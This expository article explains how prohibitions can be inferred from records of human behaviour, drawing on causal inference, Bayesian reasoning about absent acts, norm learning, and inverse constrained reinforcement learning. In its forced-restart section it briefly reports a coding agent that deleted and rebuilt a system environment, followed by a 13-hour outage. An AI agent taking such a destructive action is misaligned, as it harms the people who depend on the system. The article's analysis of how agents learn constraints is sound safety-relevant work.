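# Inferring prohibitions from records of human behaviour

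## What a log contains and what it means to infer a prohibition from it

Inferring prohibitions from behaviour means using records of what people did to work out what one must never do. Engineers face this problem when they train software on records of human work. Medical researchers have long faced a version of it, because they often have to judge a treatment's danger from ordinary patient records instead of an experiment. In both fields, people seldom or never took the actions that matter most, so the records contain little about what those actions would have done.

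Surgeons followed one such prohibition for decades, although it was largely wrong. Adrenaline mixed into a local anaesthetic narrows the blood vessels, which makes the numbness last longer and reduces bleeding. Medical schools taught students never to inject the mixture into fingers, toes, noses, ears or penises, for fear that the tissue would die from lack of blood. A 1944 textbook by Bunnell and Boyle, which the case report *Epinephrine-Containing Digital Nerve Block* cites, warned that gangrene often followed in fingers. The operating records of surgeons who obeyed would have contained many finger operations and many uses of adrenaline elsewhere in the body, but almost none in fingers. A system trained on those records could reasonably have inferred that the surgeons had a rule against injecting adrenaline into fingers.

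The belief that injecting adrenaline with anaesthetic kills fingers was mostly false. Shojaei, Heidari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Stratified Use of Topical and Infiltrative Local Anesthetics in High-Risk Dermatologic Surgery*, count well over 200,000 injections with adrenaline, most of them in the feet, without one confirmed case of a finger or toe dying because of it. The old injuries probably had another cause. A literature review found 48 cases of dead digits from 1880 to 2005, and 42 of them came from before the 1950s, when the usual anaesthetic was procaine, which turns acidic in storage. The risk from adrenaline may not be zero, since *Epinephrine-Containing Digital Nerve Block* itself describes a patient with no known vascular disease who lost a fingertip. But the rule against using it has persisted despite losing most of its support. Shah, Sattar and Rashid (2025), in *Myth or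 Modality?*, surveyed orthopaedic surgeons in Pakistan and found 318 who used anaesthetic with adrenaline. Of these, 166 thought that it should not go into fingers and toes, and only 17 said they used it there.

### The parts of a log

A log is a record of situations, the acts people took in them and, sometimes, what followed. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta set out that year to build one by collecting its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements, so that AI models could learn routine computer work such as choosing from dropdown menus. After protests, Meta let employees pause the tracking for up to 30 minutes during sensitive tasks. It later suspended the programme when an engineer discovered that the data was accessible across the company. Such a log records acts in fine detail but contains very little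 about the reasons for them. The pauses would also have removed many of the moments when people were handling passwords or immigration papers, which are the most useful moments for learning what a careful person avoids.

Some notation helps. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work with a streaming service that recommends one item to each visitor. Every entry in its log has a situation X (who the visitor is, the time of day), an act A (the item on display) and an outcome, here written Y (whether the visitor played it). The behaviour policy is the probability with which the people in the log took each act in each recorded situation:

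π₀(a | x) = P(A = a | X = x)

Douglas and colleagues call it the logging policy. In their setting, a designer sets these probabilities and so knows them, but an analyst using records of human work has to estimate them from how often people took each action.

The potential outcome, Y(a), is what would have followed in a given case had someone taken act a, whether or not anyone did. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025), in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, illustrate it with mobile stroke units, ambulances whose crews can diagnose and treat a stroke on the spot. Each patient has one potential outcome under the mobile unit and another under an ordinary ambulance. The record contains only the outcome under the vehicle that came, and the other can never be observed. So any statement about what an avoided act would have done has to rest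 on other cases and on assumptions about how those cases compare.

### The rule people followed and the harm the act would do

Someone who searches a log for prohibitions may want to recover the rule people were following or to learn which acts would do unacceptable harm. These goals are easy to confuse, and they require different evidence.

In machine learning, constraint inference means estimating the rules that demonstrators obeyed. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines its field as inferring the implicit constraints that expert agents adhere to. Formally, the target is a set of pairs (x, a), where a is an act that the experts treated as off limits in situation x. The definition does not include what the act would have caused.

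Let the potential outcome Y(a) be 1 if something bad would happen were action a taken, and 0 otherwise. The harm of a in situation x is measured by E[Y(a) | X = x], the average of Y(a) over cases in that situation, and usually by how this compares with E[Y(a′) | X = x] for some alternative a′. How much harm is too much is a judgement that cannot be derived from a log.

The rule against injecting adrenaline into healthy fingers prevents hardly any harm. A system that copied the surgeons would commit over-prohibition, which is forbidding an act that is harmless or useful. Infant sleep illustrates the opposite error, under-prohibition, which is permitting an act that does unacceptable harm. Books published between 1943 and 1988 advised parents to put babies to sleep on their fronts. *Infant sleeping position and the sudden infant death syndrome* (2005) pooled the studies available by 1970 and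 found that the odds of sudden infant death were about three times as high for front sleeping as for back sleeping, though with a wide margin of error (a 95% interval from 1.15 to 7.47). It estimates that a proper review in 1970 might have prevented more than 10,000 deaths in the UK and at least 50,000 across Europe, the USA and Australasia. A log of nurseries from those decades would have shown a common practice that experts approved, so a system that learned only people's rules from it would have permitted front sleeping, and perhaps preferred it.

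Copying the rule still has some merit, because a needless ban on adrenaline means a shorter-lasting anaesthetic and more bleeding, while a missing ban could mean a lost finger. Shojaei and colleagues still advise against adrenaline in fingers with critically poor blood flow or severe spasms of the vessels, but they reject a single yes or no for all patients. A prohibition should therefore specify the situations in which an act must not be taken. "No adrenaline in fingers" and "no adrenaline in fingers with critically poor blood flow" are different prohibitions, and they cannot be told apart using a log without measurements of blood flow. Copying also does not help at all where people did not know about the harm, as with the infants.

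### Why an act may be rare

Neither target follows directly from the fact that people seldom did something. The same low count can come about in at least six ways:

- People expected harm. Of the 80 surgeons in the Pakistani survey who did not use anaesthetic with adrenaline at all, 53 gave the risk of tissue death as their reason. The expectation can be mistaken, as it mostly was here.
- They had no opportunity. Patients who live outside the range of a mobile stroke unit never get one, and nobody is withholding it for their safety.
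- They had no motive. Few engineers delete a working database, because the job rarely calls for it. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the corresponding assumption explicit: the method takes the reward function, a numerical account of what the demonstrators were trying to achieve, as already available. Without one, a forbidden act and a pointless act look alike.
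- The act cost them too much. Shah and colleagues mention fear of lawsuits alongside fear of tissue death. A lawsuit is a cost to the surgeon, whatever happens to the finger.
- They were used to doing something else. Another 20 of those 80 surgeons cited surgical tradition.
- A rule forbade the act, with no harm behind the rule. Procaine went out of use around 1948, but textbooks and teachers kept the ban on adrenaline.

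A surgeon may well have three of these reasons at once. The 53 who worried about the finger and the 20 who followed tradition would leave identical entries in an operating log, so what an action's absence from the log can prove depends on how often people had both the chance and a reason to act.

### Three conditions for reading an effect from records

To estimate the harm itself, an analyst needs the outcomes of cases in which people performed the act, and those cases must be able to stand in for the rest. Three conditions together make such an estimate possible. *DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) states them for logged decisions in general, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts them to the human ratings used to train language models.

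Consistency means that the outcome on record after an act is the potential outcome of that same act:

if A = a, then Y = Y(a)

This assumption fails when one label covers several different acts. "Anaesthetic with adrenaline" meant procaine in one decade and lidocaine in another, and pooling the two would attribute harm from the acidic procaine mixture to the lidocaine mixture used today. The assumption also fails when an act in one case changes the outcome in another. Douglas and colleagues give the example of social platforms, where what one user sees affects what others do.

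No hidden context means that, among cases with the same recorded situation, the choice of act had nothing to do with how the case would have turned out:

Y(a) ⊥ A | X, for every act a

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". In medicine, the condition requires the data to include everything that clinicians use to choose a treatment (*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, 2025). This condition is hard to meet. The hand surgeon Lalonde (2017) used adrenaline in every finger whose tip refilled well with blood before the operation, and had no dead finger in well over 2,000 cases. If the log omits the refill test, readers can't tell that a surgeon had already checked these fingers, and the cases seem to represent fingers in general. Shojaei and colleagues make a similar point about the larger series, most of which left out patients with obvious signs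 of poor blood flow or used adrenaline sparingly in the worst cases. They attribute the clean record partly to real safety and partly to selection.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe a similar problem in AI training data. Medical experts ask a chatbot more specialised questions than laypeople do, get answers full of jargon, and also prefer such answers. If the data omits who is an expert, a model trained on it may predict that people in general like jargon. Assigning questions to raters at random would remove this bias, just as choosing recommendations at random does for the streaming service. But nobody randomises what engineers or surgeons do in their ordinary work. Watson, Glass and Petito (2025), in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, point out that nobody can test whether the condition holds from the data alone.

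Positivity, also called overlap, means that every act under comparison had some chance of occurring in every kind of situation under study:

π₀(a | x) > 0, for every such a and x

Watson and colleagues distinguish failures of positivity where the act is impossible (a person born without a uterus cannot have a hysterectomy) from those where the act is possible but, by chance, rare or missing in the data. More data can fill only the chance gaps. Unlike hidden context, a failure of positivity is at least partly visible in the log. It is also close to inevitable for prohibitions, because the better people obey one, the fewer outcomes of the forbidden act there are from which to judge whether they were right to obey. Tamano observes that real systems often violate positivity because they enforce safety rules, as when clinical guidelines exclude a treatment for certain patients.

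When all three conditions hold, the unobservable quantity equals one that an analyst can compute:

E[Y(a) | X = x] = E[Y(a) | A = a, X = x] = E[Y | A = a, X = x]

The first step uses the absence of hidden context, which makes the cases in situation x where people took act a typical of all cases in x. The second uses consistency, which lets the recorded Y replace Y(a). Positivity guarantees that x contains cases where people took a, and the right-hand side is the average outcome among them.

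### An invented example: the forced restart

These distinctions already matter in the work software agents do. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* relays a Financial Times report that in December 2025 engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system, and that the agent chose to delete the environment and rebuild it. A 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon blamed user error, specifically badly configured access controls, not AI.

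The example that follows is simpler, and it is invented, numbers included. An agent learns to maintain servers from a log of 10,000 sessions by human engineers. As far as the log goes, the situation was the same in every session. In some of them the engineers forced a restart, which means that they rebooted the machine without waiting for its running work to finish. The log contains these counts:

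| | Forced restart | No forced restart |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 102 | 9,898 |
| Sessions with an outage | 2 | 99 |

The log does not record traffic. In 2,000 of the sessions, someone had already drained the server by sending its users' requests to other machines, so that a restart would interrupt nobody. The engineers knew which servers had been drained. They forced 100 of the restarts on drained servers and 2 on servers that had not been drained. A forced restart causes an outage 1% of the time if the server is drained and 60% if it is not.

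Draining is hidden context here because it influenced the engineers' choice and also changes what a restart does. The agent needs the prohibition "never force a restart on a server that still carries traffic", but its log contains almost no such restarts and no field that would identify them.

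## How much the absence of an act can show

Suppose no engineer in those 10,000 sessions deleted a backup. How strongly this suggests a rule against deleting backups depends on how often engineers would have deleted them if they had been free to.

Let F stand for "a rule forbids the act". An opportunity is an occasion on which someone could have taken the act and might have had a reason to. Let n be the number of opportunities, and p the probability that a person takes the act at any one of them if no rule forbids it. If there is a rule and everyone obeys it, the log is certain to contain no cases. If there is no rule, people pass up each opportunity with probability 1 − p, and they pass up all n with probability (1 − p)^n, provided that the opportunities are independent of each other. Bayes' theorem then gives the probability of a rule after n opportunities without a single case:

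P(F | no case in n) = P(F) / [P(F) + (1 − P(F)) (1 − p)^n]

P(F) is the prior, the probability one would have given to the rule before looking at the log. The likelihood ratio, 1/(1 − p)^n, is the factor by which the absence multiplies the odds that a rule exists. With 1,000 opportunities and a prior of 10%, the results are:

| p | Cases expected without a rule | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a rule |
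|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | about 23,000 | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 1 | about 2.7 | 23% |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | about 1.1 | 11% |

For small p, the likelihood ratio is close to e^(np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the number of cases expected without a rule. Seeing no cases makes a rule nearly certain if ten were expected, but is only weak evidence if one was.

Ecologists use the same equation to decide whether they have rid an island of rats. Ramsey, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Invasive species eradication*, imagine two islands where equally thorough searches find no rats. Poisoned bait covered all the ground on the first island but left large gaps on the second. The first island is more likely to be free of rats, because its prior probability of eradication was higher. A manager who was 90% sure before searching would become 95% sure if a search with a 53% chance of finding any survivors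 found none. Becoming 99% sure would require a search with a 91% chance. The ecologists choose where to put their traps and can measure how well a trap detects a rat at a given distance, but nobody arranges ordinary work so that a permitted act would show up in the log.

*Batrachochytrium salamandrivorans (Bsal) not detected in an intensive survey*, which reports a search for a fungus in wild North American amphibians, distinguishes the chance that a search misses a species that is present from the chance that the species is present after a search has missed it. The first, (1 − p)^n, is easy to mistake for the second, but only the second depends on the prior.

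The equation also assumes perfect obedience, so a single recorded case would refute the rule, but people sometimes break rules they usually follow. In the restart example, engineers forced restarts in 5% of the sessions on drained servers. At that rate, the 8,000 sessions on loaded servers would have contained about 400 forced restarts, but they contained 2. If engineers who follow a rule break it once in 1,000 sessions, those 2 restarts count against the rule by a factor of 2,500, while the 7,998 sessions without one count for it by a factor of more than 10^170. The 5% may be too high for loaded servers, since engineers may drain a server because they are about to restart it, but a tenth of that rate would still leave overwhelming evidence for the rule. However, the agent cannot do this calculation without knowing which servers were drained. It sees only 102 forced restarts in 10,000 sessions,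 which give no sign of a rule.

### Counting the opportunities

Both p and n are hard to get from a log, because people seldom record what they could have done but didn't. Deleting backups makes sense mainly when a disk is full. If a disk was full in 50 of the 10,000 sessions, n is 50, and the other 9,950 sessions add no evidence. Engineers who were free to delete backups might have done so in 20% of those 50 sessions, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 70,000. At 5% the ratio would be 13, and at 1% only 1.7.

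The value of p has to come from something other than the missing act. Surgeons' use of adrenaline elsewhere in the body is a rough guide to how often they would have used it in fingers if that were allowed. Some algorithms calculate the expected rate from a known reward.

Opportunities are also rarely independent. Suppose ten engineers produced the whole log, and without a rule each would have a 10% chance of being someone who deletes backups and would otherwise never delete one. The chance that none of the ten would ever delete backups is then 0.9^10, or 35%, so the likelihood ratio in favour of a rule is at most 2.9, even after a million sessions. Similarly, more records from surgeons who learned from the same textbook will not distinguish a shared habit from a rule.

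The epidemiology paper *The exposure potential restriction rule revisited* (Labrecque, Poole and Stang, 2025) defines a person as having exposure potential if no characteristic or experience entirely prevents them from receiving the treatment under study. It concludes that studies of a treatment's effect do not always need to leave out people without exposure potential, and that doing so can make bias worse, since these people can still help to show what happens without the treatment. When inferring a rule, however, a case in which someone could not do the act should not count towards n, because they would not have done it whether or not there was a rule.

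It is hard to decide who could not have done the act. Labrecque and colleagues give the example of patients with a history of bone marrow suppression, who should never be given the drug clozapine but could physically swallow the pill. An analyst who excluded all these patients from the count because nobody ever gives them the drug would discard the evidence for that rule. Labrecque and colleagues also found it hard to think of cases with truly no exposure potential. In practice, "no exposure potential" often means that exposure is extraordinarily unlikely, and a prohibition may be the reason.

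Recommender systems face the same ambiguity whenever a viewer has not played a film, because the viewer may dislike it or may never have seen it on offer. Exposure models split the probability of a play into two parts: μ, the probability that the viewer saw the film on offer, and θ, the probability that they play it if they did. The probability that a viewer who did not play the film had nevertheless seen it is

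μ(1 − θ) / (1 − μθ)

Suppose 30% of viewers who see a film listed on a streaming service play it. If the service showed it to 2% of viewers, the probability that a viewer who did not play it had seen it is only 1.4%. If the service showed it to 90%, that probability is 86%, and not playing the film is some evidence about the viewer's taste. The same method works for prohibitions. If each session i offered a real opportunity with probability μᵢ, the product of the terms (1 − μᵢp) replaces (1 − p)^n. But unless the analyst adds further assumptions, records of plays alone determine only μθ, the probability that a viewer both sees the film and plays it. A streaming service can solve this problem by logging what it displayed, but there is no comparable log of the options an engineer thought of.

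### The rule of three

A statistical shortcut for zero counts does not use p, but it answers a different question, which is how likely an event could be when it has not yet been observed. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report operations without a disaster. If an event has probability r, the chance of n cases without it is (1 − r)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives roughly 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. The approximation is good even for small samples, giving 15% for 20 cases when the exact figure is 14%. They applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series.

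For the backups, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of deletion of 3 in 10,000 sessions, or 6% if we count only the 50 sessions with a full disk. This bound does not show why the rate is low. A rate under 6% could reflect a strict rule against deletion or engineers who prefer to buy a bigger disk. The bound also does not show how much harm a deletion would do.

An analyst who has no idea what p should be might use 3/n from the same log, which would be circular. The likelihood ratio then comes out at about 20 for any n, so every act that nobody took appears to be probably forbidden unless its prior probability of being forbidden was low. Choosing a high p to be cautious has the opposite effect in this equation, because the more often one expects an act, the more its absence counts as evidence of a rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns more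 generally that upper bounds chosen to be conservative can backfire in later calculations. It recommends putting what one knows into the prior, since priors meant to express ignorance can conflict. After 1,000 cases with no events, two standard ones estimate the rate at 0.1% and 0.05%.

### False prohibitions from unused alternatives

Some algorithms go from absence to prohibition without estimating p. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) presents one for software agents that join a group and have to work out its norms, or shared rules, by watching. The newcomer has the same library of plans as everyone else. It observes a run of behaviour and infers the goal and the plan behind it. It then generates every other plan that leads from the same starting point to the same goal. Any step or state that appears in an alternative but not in the observed plan becomes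 a potential prohibition, and remains one until the newcomer sees somebody take that step or enter that state.

Suppose a traveller flies from Aberdeen to Paris through Amsterdam when a route through London also exists. The algorithm immediately marks London as a potential prohibition. If the two routes are equally good, so that p is one half, ten travellers who all avoid London give a likelihood ratio of 1,024, and the suspicion is reasonable. If London costs so much more that only 1% would choose it, the ratio is 1.1. The algorithm treats both cases alike, and Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge that differences in cost produce false positives. A later version, which tolerates occasional violations, compares how often people avoided an act with how often they performed it. But an act that nobody ever performed counts as potentially prohibited even if there is no record of anyone avoiding it,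 so n can in effect be zero.

Real prohibitions can also lead the algorithm to infer false ones. If rules forbid the only two squares that lead to a third, nobody reaches the third, and the algorithm marks it as forbidden too. Oren and Meneguzzi consider this harmless because an agent that obeys the rules could never get there, but that is true only as long as the newcomer has no route that the others lacked.

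Using Bayes' theorem does not by itself prevent such errors. The learner in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) learned most of the norms of experienced agents within 300 steps, but its precision was low in most cases, meaning many of the norms it inferred were not real. The paper attributes part of the problem to "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions", where the agents happened not to do something and the learner took this for obedience.

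### What people infer from what others do

People seem sensitive to how surprising an absence is. In two experiments, *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2017) varied how strongly participants should have expected an event to be absent. Participants were more inclined to see a pattern when the absence was less likely to be due to chance, as a simple Bayesian model predicts.

Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, studied how people infer the norm itself. They showed 200 Americans two illustrated stories in which someone broke a possible norm. In one, a diner left a tray on the table instead of returning it, and in the other, a pedestrian dropped some crumpled paper instead of holding on to it. An onlooker could then object or stay silent. Some participants estimated quantities used in the inference, such as how likely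 someone is to litter if they want to and a norm forbids it. Others judged how likely the norm was after seeing what people did. Tan and Ong used the first set of answers to calibrate several models and compared the results with the second set.

The models differ in how a norm affects behaviour. In the fully connected model it changes what people want and also acts on their behaviour directly. In the joint-effect model desires are independent of norms, though both influence action. In the desire-mediation model a norm works only by changing desires. Two reduced models leave out either norms or desires. Their correlations with participants' judgements were:

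| Model | Tray | Litter |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Joint effect | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Desire mediation | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the fully connected model, mainly because participants directly judged that norms affect both desires and acts. The correlations support it less strongly. In the tray story, a model without norms did just as well, and many participants were sure of the norm before they saw anybody act. The experiment also used single acts, so it cannot show how people would treat an act's absence over many occasions.

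Its most useful result for reading logs is that belief in the norm fell when the pedestrian littered and rose again when the onlooker objected. A log that included reprimands, rejected changes and reversed decisions would therefore contain evidence about rules that a list of acts lacks. *NormGym* (2026), a test in which AI agents join a group with unknown norms, also suggests that enforcement helps distinguish a norm from a habit. It took eight norms that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had handled perfectly and gave all the other agents an extra habit, which nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, although it kept a perfect score on only six of the eight. Inferring norms is still a weak point for such agents, since telling the model the true norm raised its rate of finishing the task while obeying the norm to 90.7%.

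### How far a rule extends

A learner who has found a rule must still decide which acts it covers. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) explains people's answers by the size principle: among nested hypotheses that all fit the examples, the smallest is the most probable. *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules* (May, 2023) illustrates this with a friend who picks a die with between 6 and 10 sides and rolls it 12 times, always getting less than 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but each particular result has a chance of 1/6 on the six-sided die and 1/10 on the ten-sided one, so the rolls favour the six-sided die over the ten-sided one by (10/6)^12, or about 460 to 1.

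In the experiments described in *Learning social rules* (2016), participants saw examples of people breaking a rule by causing some outcome. The participants extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but not to people who merely failed to prevent an outcome. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single example was enough. The size principle alone can hardly explain such confidence, since one example favours a hypothesis over one twice its size by only 2 to 1. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people begin with a strong prior for act-based rules because they have already learned that most rules concern what one does.

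People do not always prefer the narrow reading. In *Rational learners and parochial norms* (Partington, Nichols and Kushnir, 2023), 480 adults and 120 children saw members of one of two unfamiliar groups break a new rule, then said whether the rule also applied to the other group. Adults and seven- and eight-year-olds adjusted their answers to the statistical evidence, while younger children tended to apply the rule to everyone. Overall, adults and children chose the wider rule more often than a Bayesian model without a built-in preference would.

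These learners saw labelled violations, whereas a log of ordinary work mostly contains examples of what people may do. With such examples, the size principle favours the smallest set of *permitted* acts that fits the log. If a wider set would have put a share p of all acts in a region that nobody entered, n acts outside that region favour the narrower set by 1/(1 − p)^n, the same factor as before. A system that sets p too high will therefore prohibit too much.

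People treat unmentioned acts differently depending on whether they learned prohibitions or permissions. *Unspoken Rules* (Nichols and Gaus, 2018) found that participants who learned prohibitions assumed that anything else was allowed, while those who learned permissions assumed that anything else was forbidden. Participants who learned one of each still tended to assume that other acts were allowed, though less so when the act might do harm. The evidence about people who learned permissions is weaker, because in two of the experiments in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) their answers did not differ significantly from chance.

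Both assumptions make sense if a teacher chose the examples. One participant, asked about mice and barns, reasoned that "if the Green barn was off limits, there would be a rule specifying that". Engineers doing their jobs are not choosing examples to teach anyone, so the absence of an act from their log does not support the same inference.

### Acts that only software can take

Labrecque and colleagues note that people also have no exposure potential when the treatment does not exist yet. Nobody received a COVID vaccine in 2019, but that does not show that doctors disapproved of it. Software agents make possible many acts that people could not perform. An engineer with the right access can read a colleague's email, but cannot read the email of 50,000 colleagues overnight or make the same change to every server in a company within a second. For such acts n is zero, so the likelihood ratio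 is exactly 1 and reading the log does not change the probability of a prohibition.

An agent may not notice that it has reached such an act. The log may contain thousands of cases in which staff opened a customer's record, and if the designers describe the act as "open a customer's record", it is plainly permitted. Opening two million records in an hour is that same act repeated, yet no human ever had the opportunity to do it, and nobody needed a rule against it. How the designers describe the act determines whether the log seems to contain abundant permission or no evidence. If it contains no evidence, they have to choose the default themselves, and they cannot base the choice on recorded harm, because nobody has done it yet.

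## How algorithms infer constraints from demonstrations

Constraint-inference algorithms calculate p, the probability that people would take an act if no rule forbade it. They start from a reward function, predict how people pursuing that reward would behave without prohibitions, and identify where the recorded behaviour differs. Researchers call the recorded people experts and their records demonstrations. The field is usually called inverse constrained reinforcement learning because it reverses constrained reinforcement learning, which starts from known rules and finds good behaviour.

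### Planning under constraints

A Markov decision process describes a task with many steps. At each step an agent is in a situation x, takes an act a, receives a reward r(x, a) and moves to a new situation, with probabilities that depend only on x and a. A policy gives the probability of each act in each situation, and a trajectory ξ is one complete run of situations and acts. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost c(x, a) and a limit ε. The agent then looks for the policy that

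maximises E[Σ γᵗ r(xₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ γᵗ c(xₜ, aₜ)] ≤ ε

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Liu and colleagues explain that the constraint is hard if costs are never negative and the limit ε is zero, because the agent may then never incur a cost. If ε is larger, the constraint is soft, and the agent may occasionally take a costly act as long as the average stays within the limit. A prohibition is a hard constraint. To infer one, an algorithm takes the trajectories and the reward as given and searches for C, the set of forbidden pairs (x, a).

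### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Many later methods build on a formulation by Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It assumes that people usually choose good trajectories but sometimes choose worse ones, with a probability that grows exponentially with the total reward R(ξ):

P(ξ | C) = e^R(ξ) / Z(C) if ξ contains no pair in C, and 0 otherwise

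Z(C) is the sum of e^R(ξ) over all the trajectories that C permits, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. For N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

P(demonstrations | C) = e^R(ξ₁) × … × e^R(ξ_N) / Z(C)^N

Because the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, the choice of C affects the likelihood in only two ways. The likelihood is zero if C forbids something that an expert did, while forbidding anything else reduces Z(C) and makes the demonstrations more likely. If C rules out trajectories that unconstrained people would have followed with probability p, then Z falls to 1 − p times its former value, and the likelihood rises by a factor of 1/(1 − p)^N. This is the same likelihood ratio as for the backups that nobody deleted, except that here p comes from the reward function.

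Forbidding more never lowers this likelihood unless it rules out a demonstration, so if C can be any set of pairs, forbidding everything that no expert did always fits best. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding constraints one at a time. Each constraint forbids a single situation, act or feature, such as driving above a certain speed. They always add the one that rules out the most remaining probability, and they stop when the next one would improve the fit too little. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and recorded distributions of trajectories, which is zero when the two are equal and grows as they differ more.

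### A grid worked by hand

Suppose people cross a storeroom of nine squares, three by three, from the middle of the left side to the middle of the right side. They can move up, down, left or right. The centre square has an open hatch, and a rule forbids stepping on it. The algorithm has the floor plan but no information about the hatch. To keep the sums short, count only routes of at most four steps that never visit a square twice, and let each step have a reward of −1.15. A two-step route is then ten times as likely as any particular four-step route. There are seven routes:

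| Route | e^R | Probability with no constraint | Probability with the centre forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the centre | 0.1 | 62.5% | 0 |
| Four longer routes that also use the centre | 0.01 each | 25% together | 0 |
| Along the top row | 0.01 | 6.25% | 50% |
| Along the bottom row | 0.01 | 6.25% | 50% |
| Sum (Z) | | 0.16 | 0.02 |

Ten people cross, all along the top row. They never enter the centre or the three squares of the bottom row. In the first round, the algorithm calculates how much probability it would rule out by forbidding each of these four squares. Forbidding the centre would rule out 87.5%, the middle of the bottom row 18.75%, and each bottom corner 12.5%. So the algorithm forbids the centre, which is correct and makes each demonstration eight times as likely.

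In the second round, the algorithm plans again with the centre closed. The top and bottom rows are now equally good, but nobody took the bottom one. Forbidding any one square of the bottom row doubles the likelihood of each demonstration, which multiplies the likelihood of all ten by 1,024. Something probably did keep these people away from the bottom row. Suppose it was a draught from a fan. The reward function counts only steps, so the algorithm cannot represent a dislike of draughts and adds a false constraint instead.

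The stopping rule may not catch this error. The divergence starts at 2.77, then falls by 2.08 in the first round and 0.69 in the second. Scobee and Sastry used a threshold of 0.1 in their main experiments, which would accept both constraints. They chose the divergence because it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, so one person who picked the top row by tossing a coin would produce the same fall of 0.69 and the same false constraint. A threshold of 1 would correctly reject the second constraint here, but it would also reject it in a storeroom where a rule really did close the bottom row.

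### Larger problems

Scobee and Sastry's own tests had similar results. On a grid of 81 squares with 100 simulated demonstrations, their algorithm found most of the constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because demonstrations heading for a goal on the right would rarely have included that move even without the ban. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, the algorithm fitted the data well but inferred many false constraints.

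Another experiment recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm detected the obstacle but also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. The reward came from recordings of people crossing the same floor before the obstacle was there. Such a comparison gives a much better estimate of p than a guess about what people want, but it requires a record from before the rule existed.

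It is impossible to check situations one by one when there are infinitely many of them, such as all the positions and speeds of a car. Later methods therefore replaced the list of constraints with a neural network φ(x, a), which gives a number between 0 and 1 for how likely an act is to be permitted. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) took Scobee and Sastry's likelihood as its starting point, and *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the resulting procedure as a loop:

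1. Train a policy to earn as much reward as possible under the current constraints.
2. Compare its behaviour with the demonstrations.
3. Adjust the network so that it forbids the rewarding behaviour that the experts did not show.
4. Repeat until the policy behaves like the experts.

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, describe two ways this approach can fail outside the demonstrations. The network's values for all the steps are multiplied together to weight a trajectory, so a single unfamiliar step with a value near 0 brings the whole trajectory's weight close to 0, even if the agent then returns to safety. A step with a value of 0.5, however, only halves the weight, and an extra reward of 0.7 is enough to cancel that. Their own method keeps the estimated value of actions in unfamiliar situations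 low, without trying to recover the constraints.

Algorithms still infer false constraints, even on small grids. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) presents MOCI, a method that learns the constraints shared by several groups of experts, along with each group's preferences. In the test, one group preferred to walk on grass and the other on rocks, but neither could enter water. Over 50 runs, MOCI found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles on average, and about 87% of the tiles it forbade were really forbidden. On a five-by-five grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods. The remaining false constraints were on tiles that no expert had visited. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues call the choice of threshold arguably the most critical step, because a low threshold forbids tiles that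 the experts merely disliked and a high one misses real constraints.

### Reading a constraint from optimality conditions

Other methods look within each demonstration for signs that something was holding the expert back. Suppose a driver would like to drive at 130 km/h, and the cost of driving at speed v is (v − 130)². An unknown speed limit θ requires v ≤ θ. If the driver has chosen the best permitted speed, there must be a number λ, called a multiplier, that satisfies these conditions:

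- 2(v − 130) + λ = 0 (stationarity)
- v ≤ θ and λ ≥ 0 (feasibility)
- λ(v − θ) = 0 (complementary slackness)

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. The multiplier λ measures how strongly the limit holds the driver back from the speed they prefer, and the last condition means that λ can be nonzero only when the driver is at the limit. If the logged speed is 100, stationarity gives λ = 60. Since λ is not zero, θ must be exactly 100, so one demonstration is enough to find the speed limit. A driver who prefers 80 and drives at 80 is not held back, so λ = 0 and we can infer only that the limit is at least 80.

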